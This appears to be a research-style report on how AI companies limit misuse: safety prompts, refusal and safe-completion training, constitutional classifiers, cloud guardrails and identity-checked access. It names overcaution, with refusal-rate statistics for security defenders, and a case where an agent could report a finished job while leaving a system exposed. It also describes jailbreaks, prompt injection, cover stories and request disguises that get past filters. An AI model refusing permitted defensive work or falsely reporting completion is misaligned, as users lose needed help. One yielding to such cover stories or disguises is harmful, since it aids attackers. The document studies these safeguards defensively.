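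But the same sentence made Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite much less useful. Its effect also depended on the language. In Chinese, it reduced the share of relevant questions Mistral answered from 75% to 30%. A company would have to test a safety prompt on each model and in each language it uses.

The unrelated questions were harmless, so the experiment measured obedience to the system prompt, not resistance to misuse. But limiting a chatbot's tasks can also prevent some misuse. A dentist's booking chatbot can refuse every programming request without working out which are malicious, and few patients will mind. This approach doesn't work for ChatGPT or Claude, because people use them for almost everything.

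### One stream of text

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one stream of text, with markers showing where each part begins. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this is a learned tendency, so a user's message can sometimes override the system prompt. Unless the company adds a filter, nothing outside the model checks that its answer follows the instructions.

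Earlier parts of a conversation also affect the next answer. In one test, Lei and colleagues first asked a chatbot assigned to personnel work a disguised question that it had previously answered. They then asked other disguised questions, with the chatbot's improper answer now part of the text it was continuing. Llama 3.3 refused only 3% of these, compared with 69% when they came at the start of a conversation. A safety prompt that works well on single messages may therefore protect much less in a long conversation.

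Companies also can't easily tell when a safety prompt has failed. *BASIS* (2026) makes this point about prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. Reminders and carefully structured prompts make such attacks less likely to succeed, but they give no signal when one does. A company that relied only on a safety prompt might learn of a failure only when the ransomware or fake article turned up elsewhere.

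*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes a 2023 study that used hundreds of thousands of malicious prompts and found that defences written into the prompt helped somewhat, but that none stopped every attack. The survey describes such attacks as probably impossible to prevent entirely, and separate detectors as generally more helpful than instructions.

### Who controls the system prompt

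Anthropic's safety instructions on claude.ai apply to people who use that website. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Anthropic advises developers who access Claude directly to add comparable safeguards. Honest developers have good reason to add them because their customers may try to misuse the product, but someone who wants harmful answers, like the operator of the Bangladeshi livestreams, has no such reason.

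Criminals can also write standing instructions that make harmful answers more likely, as GTG-2002 did with the cover story about security testing. Claude received that story with each new task, in the same way it would have received a reminder to behave responsibly.

The company that runs a model can add safety text to the prompt on its own servers, where a developer can't delete it. Anthropic can do this when its classifiers detect possible malware. The text only makes the model less likely to comply with a harmful request, and the developer's instructions may counteract it. No company can add this text to an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer.

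## Teaching a model which requests to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and a safety prompt mostly strengthens the refusals it has already learned. Training changes the model's parameters, so a trained refusal doesn't disappear when a customer writes their own system prompt.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model that has only learned to continue text has little tendency to refuse anything. Developers usually start changing this by collecting requests together with the answers they want, and adjusting the model's parameters to make those answers more likely. A request for ransomware might be paired with a polite refusal, and a request for backup software with working code. The model needs both kinds of example, because if it saw only refusals it might learn to decline anything that mentions encryption.

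Preference training comes next. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better ones. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. It typically predicts the chance that a judge will prefer answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If a refusal scores two points more than an answer containing malware, the predicted chance is about 88%. Through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the developer then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This also passes on the judges' habits. If they prefer a refusal whenever a request merely sounds alarming, the model learns to over-refuse.

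A model can learn from examples and preferences without seeing the rule behind them. For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI instead used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the written rule. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A model receives a request along with the relevant safety policy and an instruction to consult it, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI removes the policy from the requests in the remaining examples and trains the new model on them, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

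Even so, o3's refusals depended heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked it twice for the same calculations about setting off a firework material from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when the request began by asking how to light the material.

### Rewarding a safe answer

Yuan and colleagues blame this on training that emphasised when to refuse rather than what makes an answer unsafe. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is called safe completions. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

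$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy has a safety score of 0, and a borderline one falls somewhere in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it explains the refusal and suggests something safe.

The scores in this table are invented, for a user who asks for ransomware.

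| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete, working program | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal that offers help with testing backups | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| A general explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. If OpenAI added them instead, the working program would score 1.0, almost as much as the one-line refusal at 1.1.

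But the last answer earns the highest reward, even though it breaks the policy slightly. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. This formula doesn't quite achieve that, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a mild violation. A lot therefore depends on how much the safety score drops for borderline answers.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier, which is close to a test of uplift. Someone who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods but not a procedure. Help with fixing faults can also count as making harm easier, which matters for people like GTG-5004, who apparently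 couldn't fix them alone.

### How safe completions compared with refusals

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is closer to what users experienced, but it is weaker evidence about the method because the two models differ in many other ways too.

OpenAI tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations, and another model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on malicious ones, though safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

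Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | How often each was judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental models | 87% with refusals, 90% with safe completions | 30% with refusals, 53% with safe completions |
| Products | 85% for o3, 90% for GPT-5 Thinking | 32% for o3, 56% for GPT-5 Thinking |

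The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety. The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating a third less often in the controlled comparison, and half as often to GPT-5 Thinking as to o3.

The automated helpfulness scores are less convincing than the human ones. The scale ran from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal and 2 for safety education, so a model could gain a point just by explaining its refusal. Someone asking for ransomware may not have found that explanation helpful. On malicious requests, the average score rose by more than a point in the controlled comparison.

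The tests covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not misinformation. The results are therefore some evidence about malicious code, which falls under illicit behaviour, but they show little about fake news. In September 2025, OpenAI nevertheless adopted safe completion as the general refusal style in its written guidance for models, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

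A model trained to refuse can learn to sound as if it is declining without reliably avoiding unsafe content. As a remedy, *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. This could make refusals more useful to honest people, but the model would still make the same mistakes about what to refuse. For example, a security worker whom it wrongly refused would still not get the answer they needed.

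### Rating a request by its technical content

The security company Irregular found the same sensitivity to wording in cybersecurity. Its *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes two requests for identical actions, which involved collecting passwords from a cloud system and deleting its activity logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other, and the stated intent was the only difference that affected the outcome.

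Irregular proposes rating each request as low, moderate or high on five parameters, regardless of what the user says about their purpose:

1. Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying fully.
2. Offensive risk is the harm that could follow if the user meant to attack someone, considering both its severity and its likelihood.
3. Technical complexity is the level of expertise the answer would demonstrate.
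4. Defensive benefit is how much the answer would improve the user's security.
5. Expected frequency is how often legitimate users would make such a request.

The next table applies these to two harmless requests, one to explain how ransomware spreads and one to plan a recovery from an attack. The ratings for those two requests are illustrative. The ratings in the last column come from Irregular's experts.

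| Parameter | How ransomware spreads | Recovery plan | Passwords and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Low | Low | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | Low | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | High | Limited |
| Expected frequency | High | High | Low |

A request's complexity matters when the answer would also save an attacker much of the work. Complexity isn't dangerous in itself, since a plan to recover a cloud system may take at least as much expertise as an attack on it.

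A developer still has to turn the ratings into a decision. Irregular gives the example of a highly restrictive policy that allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Both harmless requests would pass. But a network administrator might ask which weaknesses would let ransomware reach the backups on a network like theirs. The answer would be more useful for defence than a general explanation, but its offensive risk might be moderate, in which case the model would refuse. The model would also refuse to write a paragraph about a ransomware attack for a novelist, because the paragraph would have no defensive benefit. Irregular acknowledges that such a policy would block many useful requests.

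Ignoring a user's claim to be a defender makes sense, because anyone can make that claim. A user's admission that they want to lock their former employer's files is much better evidence of intent, because honest people rarely say they plan to commit a crime. Under OpenAI's policy, if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else. Users can easily evade this rule by starting again without the admission, but it hardly affects honest users.

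Irregular's experts rated requests by hand, and a chatbot would need a classifier to do this automatically. The framework also applies to one request at a time, so it can miss harmful work split across several. Irregular describes the framework as a structured summary of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether the administrator's question carries low or moderate risk, and under the restrictive policy that rating would determine whether the administrator gets an answer.

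### Refusals that security defenders received

Models from 2024 refused 291 of the 2,390 requests, or 12.2%, from people defending systems in the US student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

The models refused some of the most important work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading activity logs, a task that rarely involves attack vocabulary.

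The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of requests contained any of these words, so roughly seven in eight refusals were of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict refusals well from a numerical representation of the request's meaning, but only slightly better than chance from the suspicious words and claims of authorisation. The models seem to have refused requests whose meaning resembled that of an attack, which is harder to fix than reliance on a list of forbidden words.

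Campbell and colleagues also report that the refusal rate reached 50% when a request included both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation. Judging by their percentages, this group had only about ten requests, so the figure is very uncertain.

The study defined refusal broadly enough to include answers that gave generic guidance without actionable detail. Training for safe completions often rewards such answers. OpenAI could count one as a safe, helpful response to a dual-use request, while a student whose server was under attack might find it no more useful than a refusal. Safe completions may therefore reduce the number of blunt refusals defenders receive without giving them much more of the detail they need.

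A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or consult a manual. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defensive agent may have neither option, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job.

These models are old, and newer ones may refuse defenders at very different rates. Refusals still burden defenders more than criminals, because an employee may have to use whichever product their company has approved, while a criminal can switch to another.

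### The same test for a false story

Irregular designed its parameters for cybersecurity, and they work less well for misinformation. For example, one user might ask for a satirical article about a mayor who puts a pigeon in charge of the buses, while another might ask for a news report that a named hospital has closed its emergency department.

In both cases, the model would do all the writing, so its contribution is high, though someone still has to publish and distribute the text. The complexity is low, since most adults could write either article. Both requests are fairly common, because hospitals and newspapers often write about closures. The requests differ mainly in risk, since nobody is likely to act on the story about the pigeon, but a false report about the hospital could send a seriously ill person to the wrong place.

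If the emergency department really has closed, the second report is a public service, and the same words should get the opposite rating. Judging a request by its content is the framework's main strength for code, but it can't determine which rating is correct here.

A model could ask for the hospital's announcement, or draft a notice with blanks for the details, instead of writing the report or refusing. For a debunked health claim, it could write an article about why people believe the claim and what the evidence shows. The reward formula would score such answers higher than a bare refusal if the policy counted false news as unsafe. But a propagandist could quickly fill in the blanks.

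There is less evidence about over-refusal for misinformation than for cybersecurity. Anthropic tests Claude on 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Including both kinds of request is a good design because a model that refused everything would score only 50%.

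Such high scores suggest that few of the requests were hard to classify. They don't show how Claude would handle two accurate but opposing articles about a bus fare, or a news report whose truth it couldn't check. A perfect score on 300 harmful requests is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. Claude complied with two of NewsGuard's malicious prompts, though NewsGuard used different prompts and tested a different version of Claude.

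### Where the written rules leave a judgement

A model that reasons about a written policy depends on what its developer has written. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and a model that departs from it needs better training. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* instead governs what people may use Claude for, and a customer who breaks it can lose their account.

Anthropic's policy prohibits creating or distributing malware and ransomware. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section on breaking into computers and networks, citing the risks of malware and large-scale attacks (Anthropic, 2025). The section now exempts security research and testing on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Claude usually can't verify that permission, but Anthropic lets security professionals apply for adjusted safeguards.

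OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five core values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The first value is faithfulness to what people actually want. Another is minimising harm, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as respecting the firm limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

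These two values can conflict over fiction. A novelist and a propagandist could both ask for a convincing news bulletin about an explosion at a power station, so understanding what the user wants from the text doesn't tell the model which of them is asking. The foreseeable consequences depend on where the bulletin will appear. A model could reasonably write it if the power station is imaginary, and ask for more context if it is real.

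Anthropic's rule against fake personas and impersonation exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" but doesn't specify where the disclosure has to appear. Readers can tell from a novel's cover that a bulletin inside is invented, and a label within the bulletin would spoil the scene. But if someone copied the bulletin onto a website, readers there wouldn't see the cover. A user may also tell Claude that an article is satire and then publish it without saying so. The separate rule against deceptive information about people and events has no such exemption, although an article that readers know to be satire presumably doesn't deceive them.

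Both companies allow some political persuasion. Constantin reports that OpenAI's models can take a side when a user asks, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists one limit, a February 2025 rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) committed to preventing its models from being used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the 2026 version with its predecessor and found these red lines unchanged.

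It is hard to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. Targeting alone doesn't make a message manipulative, since much ordinary campaigning is targeted, including a leaflet for pensioners about bus fares. Anthropic focuses instead on deception, prohibiting false or misleading political information and hiding who sponsored a message. These rules are easier to apply to the Chinese accounts posing as Americans than to the leaflet. If every sentence in the leaflet is true but it leaves out the new buses that the higher fares will pay for, someone still has to decide whether it is misleading.

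Anthropic's rules are most specific about fabricated news. They prohibit fake media outlets, networks of supposedly independent sites that hide a common source, and attempts to plant misleading material where search engines or AI systems will find it. They also prohibit selling such services. The LKM agency's 70 newspapers would break several of these rules. But a single request rarely reveals such a network, so the rules are more useful for deciding whether to close an account than whether to answer a message.

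OpenAI also emphasizes honesty, which Newsroom America describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. If a model writes a false article on request and tells the user that it is false, it has arguably been honest with the user, and only the readers will be deceived, so the case against writing the article rests mainly on harm. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. This should help when a user presents an invented event as fact, but a premise that the model can't check may still be true.

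Examples could show a model how to resolve such conflicts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which the user openly asks for election lies would have such an obvious answer. A more useful example would have the user ask for an unlabelled bulletin and give a plausible but unverifiable explanation, and would show what the model should write.

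Models don't always follow clear rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the 2026 Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against developers' written rules and found that GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The audit focused on comparisons in which the developer's own model also graded the answers, so a model that misinterpreted a rule could break it and still give itself a good mark.

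## Filters that check requests and answers

A filter is a separate classifier that only judges requests and answers, whereas a model trained to refuse has to judge a request while also trying to be helpful. A company can change the filter without retraining the main model, and a jailbreak that works on the model may not work on the filter.

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It built them to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well filters block ransomware and misinformation. Anthropic has since built filters for cybersecurity too.

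### From a written list to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters based on a plain-language list of content to allow and content to block, called a constitution. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A similar list for malware might allow explanations of how to encrypt backups but block programs that encrypt files for ransom. Listing the allowed content helps the filters learn where the boundary is, which reduces false alarms.

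A version of Claude without trained refusals then writes requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes examples that contain accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the remaining examples by having models translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks. They then add ordinary requests collected from contractors and train smaller models on the whole set. If a new threat appears, they can edit the list and repeat the process.

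The input filter reads the whole request before the answer begins. The output filter has less to go on, because a chatbot displays its answer as it writes it and can't take back what the user has already read. After each small piece of text, the filter therefore estimates

$$P(\text{the whole answer will be harmful} \mid \text{the text so far})$$

and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. This works only if the surrounding software obeys the filter. In one test, a programming error let the chatbot send up to 128 more pieces of text after the filter had flagged an answer.

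### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten test questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use.

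An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, was much more practical. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, and the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. They also increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

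A longer list of forbidden subjects leads to more false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-alarm rate on claude.ai was about 1.74%. Even the chemical-weapons version affected people asking about chemistry more noticeably than other users. A malware filter would probably affect programmers in the same way, and they are a much larger group of users.

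In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone spend a week trying to get eight questions about chemical weapons past the filters. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight questions past the filters in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that a real attacker would have a harder time than the test's participants. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week. In practice, the company could investigate users who kept setting off the filters and fix weaknesses as it found them.

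The point about the grader is convincing for chemical weapons but less so for ransomware. Without a grader, someone would have to test a chemical weapon recipe in a laboratory, whereas a criminal can run a program on a spare computer and see within minutes whether it encrypts the files. Attackers trying to get past a malware filter may therefore get nearly as much feedback as the participants did.

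### A cheaper version in 2026

One of the original filters read only the request and the other read only the answer, which let users disguise a request so that neither looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. This filter was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

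Using two stages reduces the computing that filters need. A lightweight first stage checks everything, and a more accurate second stage checks only what the first one flags. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user, so the first stage can be oversensitive.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reads the main model's internal representation of the conversation instead of the text. It calculates

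$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where *a* is that representation, *w* is a list of weights learned from examples, *b* is a constant, and σ again gives a result between 0 and 1. Because the model has to produce *a* anyway, the probe costs almost nothing.

The table compares the four designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

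| Design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost, compared with the original | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the original filters still added about 24% to the computation needed to answer requests, the final version would add less than 1%, which is little enough to run it on every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on a month of real traffic, and the probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage.

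The improvement in robustness is less certain, because attackers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, and would have found just three or four at the original design's rate. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguising a request to get past a filter can also make the model less useful. When the researchers applied two disguises of this kind to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The size of the drop varies, though, so an attacker might find a disguise that lowers the score much less.

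### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate filter will usually be wrong when it flags a request, because so few requests are malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 100 million requests and 1,000 of them are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds 950 malicious requests but also flags about 100,000 innocent ones, so the share of flags that are right is

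$$\frac{950}{950 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Catching more of the malicious requests would hardly change this share. If the filter caught all 1,000, the share would still be only about 1%. To raise it, the company has to reduce the false alarms.

It could add a second stage that keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. If the second stage's mistakes are independent of the first's, the numbers look like this:

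| | Malicious | Innocent | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | about 900 | about 1,000 | about 47% |

Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. If all these requests arrived in one day and each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need about 20 reviewers instead of more than 1,000. But the second stage also discards some correct flags, so the number of malicious requests that get through rises from 50 to almost 100.

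The assumption that the two stages make independent errors matters, because both might wrongly flag an innocent request to review security code for the same reason. If the second stage kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, only about 4% of the remaining flags would be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier. Because they measured this on jailbreak attempts, the result shows that one stage may catch attacks the other misses, but it is weaker evidence about whether the two stages raise false alarms on the same innocent requests.

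Their final version refused 0.05% of requests. At that rate, a service that receives 100 million requests would refuse 50,000 of them. Even if those included all 1,000 malicious requests in the invented example, only 2% of the refusals would be correct.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Closing an account because of a flag that is 1% likely to be right would be unfair. Sending the request to a less capable model does much less harm to an honest user, and Anthropic has used this approach for some of its newest models.

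### Filters for cybersecurity

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. When the filters on Fable 5 detected cybersecurity work, they passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. SC Media reports that these filters have two stages, the first of which monitors the model's internal activity. This design is similar to the one Anthropic uses for weapons.

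Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The filters are meant to block everything in the first, which includes ransomware and any help with writing, improving or debugging malware. The second covers work that both professionals and criminals do, such as penetration testing, which the filters also block for now. The third covers lower-risk work such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. The fourth covers ordinary defence, including analysing malware, which the filters should allow.

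These rules would have hindered both criminals in Anthropic's August 2025 report. GTG-5004 apparently couldn't fix faults alone, and the first group includes debugging malware. GTG-2002 claimed to be an authorised security tester, but requests in the second group are blocked even if the user has permission. If a request were passed to a weaker model, the outcome would still depend on that model's own safeguards, and the claim to be an authorised tester might work there.

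Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the third group. It calls this a "safety margin", because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that about 5% of a typical user's requests triggered Fable 5's filters. In the invented example, that would be 5 million flags, of which at most 0.02% could be correct. He wanted Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%, but argued that users' realistic alternative was having the older model all the time.

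Anthropic can narrow the margin later, as it did for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. By August 2026 it had cut those blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

The published results on attacks are harder to interpret than those for the weapons filters. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter stopped one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Stopping that technique was important because it had prompted US export controls, but a filter built in response to a known attack should do well against it. The figure doesn't show how well the filter would stop unfamiliar attacks.

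Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. It also reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but less serious ones may exist. "Critical" is the highest level on a scale that the company drafted, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use.

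The filters must also compensate for weaknesses in the model. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* confirmed that the newest Fable still has strong safeguards in both subjects.

OpenAI uses a similar combination of trained refusals, filters and later review. For GPT-5.6, it added filters that read the model's internal activity. For GPT-6 Astra, it made the safeguards better at taking other conversations into account, which could help detect malware requests that a user has split into harmless-looking parts. The company's announcement gave a figure only for Astra's own refusals, not for the filters.

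### Three cloud platforms compared

Companies that build a chatbot on a cloud platform can use the platform's filters. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters on three large, unnamed platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells products for protecting AI systems.

The team used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had already worked as jailbreaks elsewhere. It set every filter to its strictest level and used the same language model on all three platforms. In a separate test of the output filters, the team turned off the input filters. The model itself refused 109 of the malicious prompts, which left 14 for the output filters to catch.

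| Platform | Malicious prompts missed by the input filter | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked by the input filter | Remaining harmful answers caught by the output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 123 (47%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 9 of 14 |
| 2 | 11 of 123 (9%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 13 of 14 |
| 3 | 9 of 123 (7%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 8 of 14 |

Unit 42 reports that Platform 1's filter missed 58 prompts, but its breakdown of them lists only 51. By either count, that filter missed far more than the other two.

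Platform 3 caught only two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but wrongly blocked 125 more harmless ones, 95 of which were about mathematics. Platform 2 looks like the better choice for most companies. Even so, at its 0.6% error rate it would block 600,000 out of 100 million harmless requests, although the harmless prompts in the test were not a sample of real traffic.

Platform 1 wrongly blocked one harmless request and Platform 2 blocked six, all of them requests to review code. Platform 3 blocked 25 requests to review harmless code. This suggests that malware filters could interfere with legitimate work, because programmers routinely ask chatbots to check their code.

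In the output test, the model's own refusals stopped 89% of the malicious prompts. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 jailbreaks, Claude stopped only 14% without the filters. The two tests used different models and different attacks, and some of Anthropic's attacks were designed specifically to defeat filters. The value of a filter therefore depends heavily on how determined its attackers are.

Unit 42 finished its tests before 10 March 2025, so the products may have changed considerably since then. The malicious prompts included requests for misinformation as well as hacking, but Unit 42 combined all kinds of harm in its results, so the figures don't show whether the filters handled one better than the other.

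### Why a false article is harder to filter

Training a classifier on synthetic examples is well suited to detecting malicious code, because the evidence that code is malicious is usually in the code itself. A language model can write thousands of examples of ransomware and of backup software, and the classifier can learn to tell them apart.

The same method works poorly for false news. Suppose a company wants to block false reports that a bank has collapsed. It could have a model write a thousand of them, along with a thousand accurate articles about banks, and train a filter on both. The filter might learn to recognise alarming language or the subject of bank failures, but it couldn't learn what makes a report false, because that depends on facts outside the text. If a bank did collapse, the filter would probably block accurate reports about it.

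Some platforms offer tools that check an answer against reference documents, but Unit 42 left them out of its tests. These tools should work well for a bank's chatbot, since the bank can supply a list of its fees. They are less useful for breaking news, because the first report of a bank's collapse has no earlier report to confirm it, even if it is accurate.

A filter can still catch known myths, and one that reads the request and the answer together could also flag an undisguised request for an invented scandal about a real politician. But neither method can identify who will publish an article, and the LKM agency's rewritten news was deceptive mainly because of who published it.

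## Checking who is asking

Defenders and criminals can send identical requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find weaknesses in "my code". A company that wants to treat the two groups differently therefore has to know something about the person asking.

Checking who is asking became more pressing in 2026, as models got better at hacking and companies blocked more requests. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic now refuse fewer requests from people who prove who they are.

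### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for more dangerous work, such as penetration testing.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must have a paid plan, protect their account with a physical security key, and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes government ID. Organisations can apply for either tier and may have to describe their security work. Approval covers only internal work on systems the user owns or has permission to test, and users can't resell their access or build it into products for customers.

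The effect of approval depends on the model. OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for Blue users, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red. Models trained for cybersecurity also require Red, and the latest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, including some to develop attacks that combine several flaws.

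| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

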